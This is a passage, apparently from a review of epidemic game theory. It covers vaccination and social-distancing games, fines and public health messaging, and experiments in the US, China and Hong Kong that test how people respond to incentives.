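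A government's aims also affect what it wants to reveal. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* finds that a government benefits from playing down an epidemic's severity if it values the economy far more than health, and from exaggerating it if its priorities are the opposite.

*Strategic Communications with Socializing Agents under Unknown Public Health Threats* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that can use both messages and penalties. Each person who goes out gains 1, minus any penalty and minus the expected severity of the disease multiplied by the share of people who go out. Some people, the socialisers, also enjoy crowds, which makes them harder to keep at home.

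Suppose 40% of people are socialisers, who all go out. Everyone else stays in if they believe severity is at least 2.5, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If they know severity is only 2.2, the government needs a penalty of 0.12 to keep them all at home. But it could instead commit to announcing only that severity is between 2.2 and 2.8. Because all levels are equally likely in the model, people would then expect 2.5 and stay in without a penalty.

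The message works only because people were already almost willing to stay in. In the model, messages are enough when private and public interests are close. When they are further apart, as when the government wants the socialisers to stay home too, the government has to use penalties. The fourth protector in the complete network is an extreme case, since a fine of 12 points can change that player's choice but no announcement about α can.

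People can also learn from a penalty. In Xu and colleagues' model, the penalty varies with severity, so people can infer one from the other. Suppose the players in the five-player game don't know α but know that the ministry fines only during severe outbreaks. They can then infer from the fine that α is 65%. The number of protectors rises from none to four, but the financial incentive accounts for only the fourth. Crediting all four to that incentive would exaggerate what a fine does when people already know their risk.

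All of this requires a government that people trust to follow its announced rule. Xu and colleagues also solve the game for a government that can't commit to a rule and find that its policies are more limited and less effective.

### Messages that hold up in the worst equilibrium

Most work on persuasion assumes that if a message allows several equilibria, people will settle on the one the sender wants. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, worked out what a sender can achieve if people always settle on the one worst for the sender. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, turned this result into a practical method and tried it on a vaccination example.

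Three people decide whether to get vaccinated, and the benefit is equally likely to be low or high. When it is low, a person who gets vaccinated loses 1 point if nobody else does and 0.9 if both others do. When it is high, the person gains 0.4 if nobody else does and 0.9 if both others do. Only the health authority knows which it is. The authority values having all three vaccinated at 6 when the benefit is low and 12 when it is high.

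An optimistic authority recommends vaccination every time. Its advice contains no information, so each person averages the high and low cases. On average, a person who gets vaccinated breaks even if both others do too, so full vaccination is an equilibrium, and the authority predicts a value of 9. But a person who gets vaccinated alone loses 0.3 on average, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and the real value may be zero. Telling the truth is safer because everyone then gets vaccinated in the high case, whatever they expect of the others, and nobody does in the low case, for a value of 6.

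Farhadi and Chli's design achieves 8.05. The authority invites people privately, one after another in random order. It invites all three whenever the benefit is high, and 68.4% of the time when the benefit is low. Each person knows this rule but not their own place in the order. Someone who expects only those invited earlier to accept still breaks even by accepting. Morris and colleagues call this condition sequential obedience. The invitations must be private because, if the authority announced the same recommendation publicly, anyone who accepted alone would lose 0.17 and everyone refusing would again be an equilibrium.

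The difference between 9 and zero is a good reason to check every equilibrium that a message allows, as with a fine. But the recipe assumes strategic complements, meaning that each person has more reason to act when others do. In the five-player game, someone who expects the earlier invitees to accept has less reason to accept, so invitations become less effective as the chain grows, and the guarantee no longer applies.

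## Extending the calculation to a whole population and over time

In the five-player game, Ana's choice can change everyone else's risk. In a country of millions, one person's choice has almost no effect on how much disease is going around, so each person can treat the level of infection as given. This makes an equilibrium easier to calculate. In the large population, unlike in the five-player game, enough protection can also make the disease die out.

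### A vaccination game for a whole population

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) models parents who decide whether to vaccinate their children against a disease that always circulates. *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) describes the same game and extends it to vaccines that sometimes fail. The original game depends on only two numbers. The first is R0, the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune. The second, r, is the burden of vaccination divided by the burden of infection, counting side effects, symptoms, lost time and money.

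Suppose a share p of newborns get a vaccine that works perfectly. If the disease persists, it settles at the level where each case infects exactly one other person, which requires 1/R0 of the population to be susceptible at any time. These people all belong to the unvaccinated share, 1 − p, so the fraction of unvaccinated people who have not yet caught the disease is 1/(R0(1 − p)). The model's death rate doesn't depend on age, so that fraction is also an unvaccinated person's chance of never catching it. Therefore:

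Lifetime risk without vaccination = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

Parents vaccinate if this risk is greater than r. As more of them do so, the risk falls, and coverage stops rising when the two are equal:

Equilibrium coverage = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

With R0 = 4 and r = 0.2, coverage is 1 − 1/3.2, or 68.75%. The disease dies out at 1 − 1/R0, or 75%, because each case then infects no more than one other person even when the disease is rare. Self-interest can't raise coverage to 75% if vaccination has any drawback, because an unvaccinated person's risk of infection falls to zero as coverage approaches that level.

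A fine of f for not vaccinating, measured as a fraction of the cost of infection, has the same effect as making the vaccine cheaper by f. It replaces r with r − f in the formula, provided f is no larger than r. The next table counts the fine as a transfer, so the average loss includes only the costs of vaccination and illness.

| Fine | Coverage | Lifetime risk if unvaccinated | Average loss per person |
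| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68.75% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 72.2% | 10% | 0.172 |
| 0.19 | 74.7% | 1% | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.21 | 100% | – | 0.200 |

A fine equal to the vaccination cost, 0.20, is just enough to reach the social optimum of 75% coverage. Once the disease is gone, the remaining parents are indifferent between vaccinating and paying this fine, so any coverage from 75% to 100% is an equilibrium. With any larger fine, everybody vaccinates.

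Coverage jumps to 100% because the risk of disease is already zero at 75% and can't fall further. Below 75%, a slightly higher fine persuades a few more parents to vaccinate, which lowers the risk and discourages the rest. At 75%, a parent who doesn't vaccinate saves 0.20 but pays a fine of 0.21, and since all parents face the same costs, the remaining quarter all vaccinate. This cancels the whole gain from the correct fine, because each parent now loses 0.20, the same as without a fine, when parents are indifferent between vaccinating and not.

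A Pigouvian fine would greatly overshoot. Below 75% coverage, each extra vaccination prevents exactly one infection. At 68.75%, a fifth of that benefit goes to the vaccinated person and four fifths to others, and just below 75% almost all of it goes to others. The external benefit of the last vaccination needed is therefore close to 1, five times the cost of the vaccine, while the next vaccination benefits nobody. The five-player game had a milder form of this problem at α = 55%, where the right charge for the last protector needed was far too high for the next.

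A health ministry would do better to set the fine slightly low. A fine of 0.19 achieves 96% of the possible gain, but only if the ministry knows how much of a burden parents think vaccination is. With the same fine, coverage is about 72% if a scare raises r to 0.3, and 100% if confidence improves and r drops to 0.15. Bauch and Earn predict that scares reduce uptake most for the diseases that spread most easily, such as measles, because coverage for these diseases is higher before a scare. In their game, if parents come to think the vaccine is worse than the disease, coverage drops to zero from about 69% when R0 is 4, and from about 92% when R0 is 16.

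### People who differ and vaccines that leak

Real parents differ in r, so coverage rises more gradually with the fine than it does when parents are identical. Suppose that r varies evenly across the population from 0 to 0.4, with the same average as before. Coverage is then about 66% without a fine, 75% at a fine of 0.30, 80% at 0.32 and 100% only at 0.40. A fine set slightly too high now raises coverage only slightly above the target. The correct fine is higher than the average r because it has to persuade a parent who is more reluctant than most. A fine that makes everyone vaccinate also does more harm than it did with identical parents. It raises the average loss from 0.177 to 0.20, because the last parents to vaccinate are the most reluctant.

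Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, derived exact charges for such populations. They assume that an unvaccinated person's risk is proportional to the share of people who are unvaccinated, so the disease disappears only at full coverage. If the expected cost of infection when nobody is vaccinated equals the most reluctant person's vaccination cost, their formulas give 50% coverage without a charge. The optimal charge is a third of that person's vaccination cost and raises coverage to 67%. Doubling the charge raises coverage to 83% but leaves the population no better off than with no charge. If people differ instead in how badly an infection would affect them, the optimal charge is a third of the vaccination cost however contagious the disease is, provided that some people would get vaccinated without a charge.

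To set either charge, the ministry needs to know how these differences are spread across the population. Amann and Alyousuf also note that some people can't safely take the vaccine or risk the disease. A uniform fine would charge them even though they have no safe option.

A leaky vaccine, which reduces each recipient's risk without removing it, can give people more reason to vaccinate when others do, rather than less. Suppose again that R0 = 4 and r = 0.2, and that the vaccine cuts the rate of infection by 58%. If nobody else vaccinates, a person's lifetime risk is 75.0% without the vaccine and 55.8% with it. That gain of 19.2 percentage points falls just short of the 20 needed to make vaccination worthwhile. If everybody else vaccinates, the risks are 61.8% and 40.5%, and the gain of 21.3 points is enough. When the disease is widespread, a leaky vaccine often only delays infection, so people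 benefit more from it once vaccination by others has lowered their exposure.

Nobody vaccinating and everybody vaccinating are therefore both equilibria. Augsburger and colleagues show that this can happen only when R0 is above about 2.62. A fine of just 0.01, a twentieth of the vaccination cost, eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody vaccinates. Coverage again jumps to 100%, but this time the jump reduces the average loss, from 0.75 to about 0.60. So an abrupt response to a fine isn't always an overshoot, and the ministry has to know how well the vaccine works to tell whether it is one.

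### Distancing that rises and falls with the epidemic

Vaccination is a single decision about a disease that is always present. In a new epidemic, people can keep changing how much they distance as the danger grows and recedes. The usual starting point is the SIR model, which divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, with shares s, i and the remainder. If time is measured in units of the average infection, the model is:

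Change in s = −k × s × i

Change in i = k × s × i − i

Here k is the number of people each case would infect if everyone were susceptible, at the current level of mixing. It equals R0 when people behave normally and is lower when they distance. Infections grow while k × s is above 1. With normal behaviour, they start to fall once s drops below 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold.

Modellers turn this into a game by letting each person choose how active to be at every moment, given the expected course of the epidemic. Being more active is riskier when many people are infectious, and being less active makes life duller or poorer. The course of the epidemic depends on everyone's choices together, and no one person can change it. In equilibrium, people's responses to the course they expect produce that same course.

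Until recently, researchers could solve such games only numerically. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found an exact solution, and proved that the strength of distancing is proportional to prevalence, the share of people currently infected, and to the perceived cost of infection. In a later version of the model, the formula is:

R0 − k = ½ × R0² × α × s_end × i

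In this formula α is not the contagion probability but the cost of an infection compared with that of complete isolation for the same length of time, and s_end is the share of the population that never catches the disease. Within any one epidemic, only i changes. If people cut transmission by 10% when 1% of the population is infected, they cut it by 20% when 2% is. (Doubling the cost of infection doesn't exactly double distancing at a given prevalence, because it also changes s_end.)

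Part of the explanation is that the model assumes the burden of distancing rises with the square of the reduction in activity. Each further reduction is harder than the last, so people cut their activity in proportion to the danger. More surprisingly, their plans for the rest of the epidemic don't complicate this rule, because two effects cancel exactly. Avoiding infection today becomes more valuable as the epidemic nears its end, because people are less likely to catch the disease later anyway. But people in this model don't know whether they have already had the disease, and the chance that they are still susceptible falls over time, which makes avoiding infection less valuable.

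The formula applies when only the susceptible person's caution helps prevent infection. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) also includes the infectious person's caution. If the two matter equally, the ½ in the formula becomes ¼. If only the infectious person's caution matters, as with a mask that blocks outgoing germs but not incoming ones, self-interested people do nothing, however high prevalence is, so a fine has the most to correct for this kind of protection.

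Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, calculated that without a vaccine, self-interested distancing never recovers more than 30% of the cost of infection, and that it helps most when R0 is around 2. This is probably because distancing can prevent only a limited share of infections. In the SIR model with R0 = 2 and no distancing, about 80% of people eventually catch the disease, although the epidemic would stop growing once 50% had caught it. Careful timing can therefore spare at most 30% of the population. With R0 = 4, the figures are 98% and 75%, which leaves 23%. The same limit applies to a fine unless the government can keep it in force indefinitely or until there is a vaccine.

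### How much infection self-interest tolerates

The gap between equilibrium and optimum can be far larger over time than in a single round. In *The social cost of contacts*, Quaas, Meya and colleagues (2021) estimated this gap for the first wave of COVID-19 in Germany. They surveyed about 3,500 people in late March 2020 on how much they had reduced their contacts and to what extent they had done so for others' sake. They used the answers in an SIR model with groups that differed by age and sex.

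In their model, purely self-interested people contain the virus by reducing their contacts until each case infects only one other person. But prevalence is much higher than at the optimum, and about 20 times as many people die. A planner would cut contacts drastically at the start, bring infections below 1 per 100,000, and then hold contacts at about a third of their normal level.

People end up distancing about equally whether they follow their own interests or the planner's policy. While most of the population is susceptible, keeping infections steady requires about the same reduction in contacts whether one person in 100 or one in 100,000 is infected. Self-interested people reduce their contacts that much only when prevalence is high enough to frighten them. The extra sacrifice under the planner's policy comes mostly at the beginning, and the benefit lasts as long as people keep distancing.

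Concern for others closed about 30% of the gap in contacts. The survey overlapped with the introduction of a national ban on contacts and relied on self-reported behaviour and motives, so both this figure and the ratio of deaths are rough. The explanation for the gap is more reliable, since it assumes only that people respond to their own risk.

Each infection also costs society more than it costs the infected person. Bethune and Korinek (2020), as summarised by Quaas and colleagues, put the social cost of an infection in the United States at 3.5 times the private cost. They found that a planner would eradicate the disease unless its social cost was very small, but self-interested people would not. Quaas and colleagues report that the ratio of social to private cost is highest when infections are rare. A likely reason is that when infections are rare and the outbreak is held steady, each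 extra case starts a chain of infections that continues indefinitely. If each case infects one other person and a vaccine is 20 infection lengths away, one extra case today leads to about 20 more. When the disease is common, an extra case makes others more careful and infects people who would soon have caught it anyway, so the chain fades sooner.

### A charge that changes over time

These results imply that a fine fixed at the start of an epidemic will soon be the wrong size. *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity* shows how to calculate a charge that varies over time. In its model, each person's incentive to cut back on activity is the sum of their own risk and the charge. The government sets the charge at every moment, knowing how people will respond.

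In this illustration with invented numbers, R0 is 3, the cost of distancing is (3 − k)², and a person's own risk supplies an incentive of 100 × i. The incentive needed for a given k is the cost of the last bit of distancing, 2 × (3 − k). The table shows the charge that keeps infections steady.

| Share susceptible | Share infected | k that keeps infections steady | Incentive needed | Supplied by own risk | Charge |
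| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 100% | 0.01% | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| About 100% | 1% | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| About 100% | 4% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With no charge, infections level off at 4%. To hold them at 0.01%, the government needs almost the largest charge in the example, because people who see no danger have no reason of their own to distance. Similarly, elimination in the vaccination game required a fine equal to the whole cost of the vaccine. The charge therefore has to be highest when the policy is working best, which is probably when the public finds it hardest to accept. It can fall later as immunity spreads and less distancing is needed.

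The right charge also depends on whether a person is susceptible, infectious or recovered. Under Bethune and Korinek's ratio, if the loss to the person infected counts as 1, the total loss to society is 3.5. A susceptible person whose outing carries a 1% risk of catching the disease already takes 0.01 of the expected loss into account and ignores the other 0.025. If an infectious person's outing carries a 1% risk of passing the disease on, the whole 0.035 falls on others. A person who has recovered and can't be reinfected does no harm by going out, so the right charge is zero.

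A government that can't tell these people apart has to charge them all the same fine. In *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, the economists Phelan and Toda (2021) describe Fenichel's (2013) finding that uniform restrictions can leave society worse off than no restrictions. Such restrictions also keep immune people at home, even though contact with them is safer than contact with someone who might be infectious. In Phelan and Toda's own model, fitted to COVID-19, restrictions on people who don't know their status reduce the welfare loss from the pandemic by less than 10%. Quarantine for people known to be infected works well even when tests miss many cases. Better testing may therefore help more than a better-calculated general fine.

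Hospital capacity is another reason for the charge to change. Once wards are nearly full, each new case worsens the treatment of everyone already ill, an external cost that doesn't exist while there are spare beds. In *Rational social distancing policy*, the cost of an infection rises steeply as prevalence nears the hospitals' limit. As that cost is set higher, peak infections fall gradually if people are left to themselves, but if the government sets incentives, they fall very suddenly at a critical value, where the best policy switches to one with a far lower peak. Near that value, a small error in estimating the harm from full hospitals could leave a government badly wrong about the right charge.

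In this model, incentives that cost the government nothing to run can bring self-interested people exactly to the social optimum. If incentives are expensive, because of administration or the distortions that taxes cause, the best ones vary less over time. A fairly steady fine might then be a sensible compromise, though the critical value also changes with how expensive the incentives are.

### Governments that move first

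In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and the others then respond. The five-player game with a fine is one, since the ministry announces the fine before anyone decides. Recent models apply the idea to large populations and add constraints on the government.

In *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, by Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), the government announces how much susceptible, infected and recovered people should socialise, and how fast to vaccinate. People lose more the further they depart from their group's guideline, and they also lose if infected. The government wants few infections, but it has a limited budget and suffers reputational damage if its rules differ from what health experts recommend.

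The simulation covers 70 days and starts with 5% of people infected. Under the best plan, the government spends heavily on vaccination at the beginning and later lets the vaccination rate fall below the recommended level. Infections stay visibly lower than under light regulation or none, and the government ends with a much smaller deficit than under light regulation. When prevalence is high, susceptible people socialise even less than recommended.

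Infected people in the model follow their guideline exactly because nothing in their payoff rewards going out, and the only part they can influence is the penalty for departing from the guideline. They would therefore follow any guideline. The model can help a government decide where to spend its money, but not how large a penalty must be before people comply. The penalty also applies to people who distance more than the guideline requires. Liu and Dayanıklı interpret it partly as lost opportunities, so it isn't a fine in the sense used for Ana and Ben.

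Their companion paper, *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (2026), takes the guidelines as given and lets people choose both how much to socialise and how fast to get vaccinated. Because the cost of vaccination rises linearly with its rate, people seek it as fast as they can until a certain date and then stop. Earlier work cited there found that self-interested people stop sooner than a planner would want, so a fine would work by making them stop later. In the simulations, strict rules for infected people early in the outbreak matter more than restrictions on susceptible people, which fits Phelan and Toda's finding about quarantine.

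### Why the models disagree about timing

The models give different dates for when people start to distance, when they distance most and when a government should intervene. Most of the differences come from a few assumptions.

In Reluga's model, nobody distances until the danger passes a threshold, whereas in Schnyder and colleagues' model people distance slightly from the first cases. The models differ because Schnyder and colleagues treat a tiny reduction in activity as almost no burden, so even a tiny risk justifies it, while Reluga treats every bit of distancing, including the first, as a real burden. In Reluga's model, a fine too small to push people over the threshold would therefore change nothing early on, while any fine would have some effect in Schnyder and colleagues' model.

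Distancing is strongest at the peak of infections in some models and after it in others. Schnyder and colleagues find that it is strongest exactly at the peak, and attribute the difference to what people know about their own health. If people know they are still susceptible, staying healthy becomes more valuable to them as the end of the epidemic approaches, so they keep getting more careful for a while after infections start to fall. When people don't know, the growing chance that they have already had the disease offsets the rising value of staying healthy.

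The expected date of a vaccine has the largest effect on policy. The sooner it will arrive, the less time people have to hold out, so both they and governments have more reason to suppress the disease. With a vaccine a year or two away, Phelan and Toda's planner starts restrictions earlier than people would on their own, makes them more gradual and keeps them long after people would have returned to normal. With a vaccine decades away, the planner at first encourages people to go out. Because most people will eventually be infected, the planner wants to reach herd immunity quickly and then impose caution to prevent infections beyond that level. The correct fine for going out would be negative to begin with, so a government that copied the policy for an imminent vaccine would fine people when it should pay them.

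The best policy also depends on how long a government can enforce its rules. Kruse and Strack (2020), in work that Phelan and Toda review, found that a planner who can impose distancing only for a limited time should wait until infections reach a certain level. Quaas and colleagues' planner can keep contacts down throughout, so it acts at once. Phelan and Toda's planner always wants to reduce activity if it can control only the present, because it takes future prevalence as given and considers only the infections that people might cause today. This motive disappears as testing improves, because undiagnosed people are then almost certainly not infectious.

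Early action does well in Liu and Dayanıklı's budget model partly because of the example's assumptions. Immunity never wears off, a vaccine is available on the first day and one person in twenty is already infected, so an early dose protects for longer and prevents more infections. In March 2020 governments had no vaccine, few tests and little idea how long people would obey, and the models' advice about timing depends most on these three factors.

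## Comparing the predictions with people who played the game

In two online experiments, paid participants played the five-player game first without a policy and then with either the 15-point fine or a three-minute video on how going unprotected harms others. If people were self-interested and understood the game, the fine would change their choices by the amounts already calculated and the video would have no effect on them.

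### The American experiment

Gallo and colleagues ran their experiment between 4 and 29 May 2020 with 400 US residents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample roughly matched the adult population in gender and region but had too few people over 55. After passing a quiz on the rules, participants played in 80 groups of five, with ten groups for each combination of network, α and policy. Each group played 20 rounds without a policy and 20 with one, and participants had 20 seconds for each decision. The instructions named COVID-19 and described its symptoms rather than presenting the game in abstract terms.

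Protection fell during the early rounds, as contributions usually do in public goods experiments, and then levelled off. At least 80% of participants in every treatment had settled into a stable pattern after ten rounds, so the main comparisons use only the last ten rounds of each part.

The next table gives the predicted share of players protecting in each case.

| Network and α | No policy | 15-point fine | Predicted rise (percentage points) |
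| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, 15% | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| Complete, 65% | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| Star, 15% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| Star, 65% | 20% | 20% or 80% | 0 or 60 |

Averaged over the four cases, the predicted rise in protection from the fine is 20 percentage points if the star groups at α = 65% stay in the good equilibrium, and 35 if they all move to the bad one. The actual rise was about 8%. After the video, protection rose by about 2%, compared with a predicted rise of zero. In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, the average effects are about 8 percentage points for the fine and 4 for the video. The raw figures may differ from these estimates partly because they use a baseline that pools all the groups, including those that later got the other policy.

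Gallo and colleagues compared each group's protection before and after its policy, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the policy had no effect, was 0.0008 for the fine and 0.008 for the video. In the regressions, the fine's effect was significant throughout, but the video's was not significant at the usual 0.05 level in the main version. Different groups received the two policies, so the researchers compared the fine with the video using a Mann–Whitney test, which gave a p-value of 0.08. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that protection rose after the fine, but only weak evidence that the fine did more than the video. The published abstract describes the video's impact as "smaller and less robust".

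The fine had a significant effect at both values of α, but the video had one only at α = 65% (p = 0.0003, compared with p = 0.5 at α = 15%).

In every treatment, participants protected more than self-interested players would. The difference is most striking at α = 15%, where without a policy nobody has a selfish reason to protect. In Gallo and colleagues' simplest regression, a participant with a middling inclination to protect would do so about 81% of the time in the complete network at this α. The average over all participants is lower because they differed a lot. The hub at α = 65% was the only position where participants could not exceed the prediction, because a self-interested player there would always protect.

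People responded to α and to their position in the network in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. Without a policy, raising α from 15% to 65% should increase the average share protecting from zero to 40%. The observed difference was about 10%. Hubs protected about 8 percentage points more often than players in the complete network, and outer players 22 points less often. The predicted differences without a policy are 20 and 30 points, averaged over the two values of α.

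### The Chinese experiment

Barak and colleagues repeated the experiment in China between 3 October and 14 November 2020, using only α = 65%. Of the 415 participants, 205 lived in Hubei and 210 came from ten other provinces. Hubei's capital, Wuhan, had the first known outbreak and went into lockdown that January.

| Policy and place | Predicted rise (percentage points) | Observed rise (percentage points) | p-value |
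| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, Hubei | 10 to 40 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| Fine, rest of China | 10 to 40 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Video, Hubei | 0 | 5.4 | 0.02 |
| Video, rest of China | 0 | 6.7 | 0.004 |

The predicted rise from the fine is an average over the two networks, and its size depends on which equilibrium the star groups reach. For China as a whole, the fine's estimated effect is 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to a little over 7. Even the smallest predicted rise is above that interval. The video's overall effect was 6.0 points, clearly different from zero.

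The fine's estimated effects in Hubei (6.0) and elsewhere (0.9) do not differ significantly (p = 0.2), and chance could easily have produced the gap. The results therefore don't show that the fine works only in Hubei, although Barak and colleagues come close to saying so. Outside Hubei, the video did better than the fine (p = 0.06), while in Hubei the two were indistinguishable. The American results lean towards the fine and the Chinese results towards the video, but neither comparison is conclusive.

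The experiments' results look less contradictory when compared at the same α. At α = 65%, the video raised protection in both countries. The American averages also include groups at α = 15%, where the video had no detectable effect.

### The star network in practice

The Chinese regressions also allow a rough estimate of how often people in each position protected without a policy.

| Position, α = 65% | Equilibrium | Social optimum | Observed, roughly |
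| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete network | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| Hub of the star | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Outer player | 0% | 0% | 59% |

In the complete network, the participants were between the equilibrium and the optimum. They did a little better than the equilibrium in which everyone protects at random with the same probability (61%). That equilibrium is probably the fairest comparison, because the participants had no way to agree on who would protect. If the choices in a group were independent, a 67% protection rate would give an average total of about 282 points, compared with 275 in that equilibrium and 299 when exactly three players protect.

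Players did much worse on the star network. Before any fine, more than half of the outer players protected themselves when none should have, and about a quarter of the hubs did not when they should have. The average group would get about 307 points, compared with 375 if only the hub protected.

Some of the unprotected hubs were acting sensibly. With so many outer players protecting, an unprotected hub's risk of infection is about 41%, just under the 45% at which protecting becomes worthwhile. An unprotected outer player's risk is only about 26%, so outer players who protect give up an average of 19 points a round.

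The 15-point fine could have made this worse by moving groups to the equilibrium in which all four outer players protect and the hub does not, but nothing suggests that groups switched. A switch would have left hubs protecting less than outer players. In the American experiment, hubs protected more, both before and after the policies (p < 0.0001). In Hubei, outer players protected about as much as players in the complete network, and hubs protected more throughout. Elsewhere in China, hubs protected as much as players in the complete network, and outer players protected about 15 points less.

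That is only mildly reassuring. Participants couldn't watch one another, so they had little chance to settle into a bad equilibrium together. Neighbours who can watch one another for months might do so. The fine also did not reduce the existing over-provision. If it raised protection by 3.4 points in every position, the average total would rise by about 3 points in the complete network and hardly change in the star.

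### Why people protected more than self-interest requires

Concern for others is one possible explanation. Before the game, participants in both countries completed a task in which they divided money between themselves and a stranger. By this measure, 58% of the Americans and 49% of the Chinese were prosocial, and nearly all the rest were individualists. Prosocial Americans were 20% more likely to protect. In Hubei the difference was 7.7 percentage points (p = 0.07), and in the rest of China it was close to zero. *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, a review of games about vaccination, describes a similar result from laboratory sessions of the game I-Vax, where prosocial players vaccinated more often than self-interested ones.

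The effect is far too small for this explanation to account for the excess at α = 15%. If every American had behaved like the individualists, the average share protecting would have been only about 12 percentage points lower.

Altruism can explain why people protected themselves in the complete network, but it can hardly explain why outer players in the star did, unless they misjudged how much they were helping others. If the other players protect at the rates observed among the Chinese participants, someone who protects in the complete network gives up about 4 points and saves the others about 24. A weight of 0.18 on other people's points (λ) is then enough to justify protecting, and plenty of people probably care that much. An outer player in the star gives up 19 points and saves the others about 6, so she would have to value their points about three times as much as her own.

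The same difficulty applies to risk aversion. In a separate task, participants earned more by collecting more boxes but lost everything if one held a hidden bomb. Based on their choices, the average participant in both countries was moderately risk-averse. In the United States, people who took more risks in that task protected less, and this effect was about half as large as that of being prosocial. The link also appeared in China outside Hubei, but not in Hubei. Moderate risk aversion can lower the risk at which protecting makes sense from 45% to about 36%. This makes protection sensible in the complete network at α = 65%, where the risk was about 41%, but not for an outer player facing 26%. At α = 15%, risk aversion explains very little, because an unprotected player's risk is at most 31.5% if at least one other player protects.

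Mistaken beliefs about what the others do could explain some of the outer players' choices. An outer player who expects nobody else to protect thinks her risk is 58%, so protecting is her best response. She never sees the others' decisions and can learn that she is wrong only from whether she gets infected. If she always protects, she never learns how safe she would have been without protection. But mistaken beliefs cannot explain all of the choices either. At α = 15%, a risk-neutral player does better unprotected whatever she believes about the others, and Americans still protected.

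There is good evidence that participants brought their real habits into the game. An infection in the game costs 100 points at any age, but real COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people, and an average 60-year-old American was 40% more likely to protect than an otherwise identical 20-year-old. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a conservatism index was also associated with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the probability of protecting. Gallo and colleagues argue that this link is causal, using scepticism about global warming as a stand-in for ideology. Their argument works only if such scepticism has no separate connection with distancing, which is a strong assumption.

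The Chinese data support the same conclusion. Half a year after Hubei's lockdown ended, people there chose protection 8.5 percentage points more often than people elsewhere who played the same game for the same pay. The two groups did not differ detectably in general attitudes to risk or in concern for others. Barak and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the outbreak, because the places with the most cases also had the strictest rules. Whichever was responsible, a model that contains only points and probabilities cannot explain the difference.

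The habits also limit what the experiments can test. When a player chose protection in a game about COVID-19 in May 2020, it is hard to know whether they were working out the best choice in the game or doing what they already did in daily life.

### A game about shields

Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, avoided this by leaving disease out of the instructions. Most of their sessions took place in Hong Kong in 2015, with 384 students. Players in groups of eight decided whether to buy a "shield", which cost 5 points and always protected them from turning "red". A player without a shield turned red with the probability given by Bauch and Earn's formula, which reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold.

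Players joined a new group every round and could not agree on who would buy. For their prediction, Lim and Zhang therefore used the equilibrium in which everyone buys with the same probability.

| Points lost by turning red | R0 | Shields needed for herd immunity | Predicted share buying | Observed share buying | Herd immunity, predicted | Herd immunity, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
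| 8 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| 40 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 16 | 4 | 6 of 8 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 80 | 4 | 6 of 8 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

The first row is the closest match to the complete network at α = 15%. Four shields would be best for the group, but no player gains by buying one. About a quarter of players bought one anyway, without any mention of disease to remind them of their habits.

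In the last two rows, players bought less protection than predicted. Random mistakes would produce this pattern, because every mistake adds protection when the prediction is zero, and most mistakes remove it when the prediction is 89%. The results from China also fit, since the hub fell below its prediction of 100% and the outer players were above their prediction of zero. So part of what looks like generosity in the five-player game may be confusion, inattention or experimentation. But the outer players' 59% is well above the 24% here, and the disease framing and concern for others could account for much of the difference. The designs differ too much to work out exactly how much each factor contributed.

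Incentives worked fairly well in this game. Making the loss five times as large raised the share of players buying from 24% to 55% when R0 was 2, and from 60% to 74% when it was 4. These rises are about 60% and 65% of the predicted ones, whereas the American fine had at most 40% of its predicted effect and the Chinese fine about a third. The stronger response is unsurprising because Lim and Zhang changed the stakes by far more than a 15-point fine does.

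Players also responded to how much protection they could get from others. In an extra version of the third game, Lim and Zhang made the risk fall in a straight line as more people bought shields. With five other buyers, a player without a shield then faced a risk of 12.5% instead of 33%. This change lowers the predicted share of buyers from 68% to 50%, and players did buy significantly less often (p = 0.02). This is evidence of free-riding as the theory describes it, although players' average behaviour doesn't match the theory exactly.

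Lim and Zhang conclude that compulsory vaccination is unnecessary when the benefit of vaccination is large enough compared with its cost, but their results make this look optimistic. Even with the strongest incentives, a third of the groups failed to reach herd immunity, compared with a predicted 5%. In the last game, when a group bought five shields instead of six, three players each faced a one in three chance of losing 80 points. A sixth shield, which cost 5 points, would have prevented this combined expected loss of 80 points.

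### Whether the policies caused the changes

Neither version of the five-player experiment included groups that played all 40 rounds without a policy. Every group stopped after round 20, read new instructions, took a short quiz and started again. Players in public goods games often contribute more after a pause like this, even when the game hasn't changed. This restart effect could explain some or all of the rise after the video.

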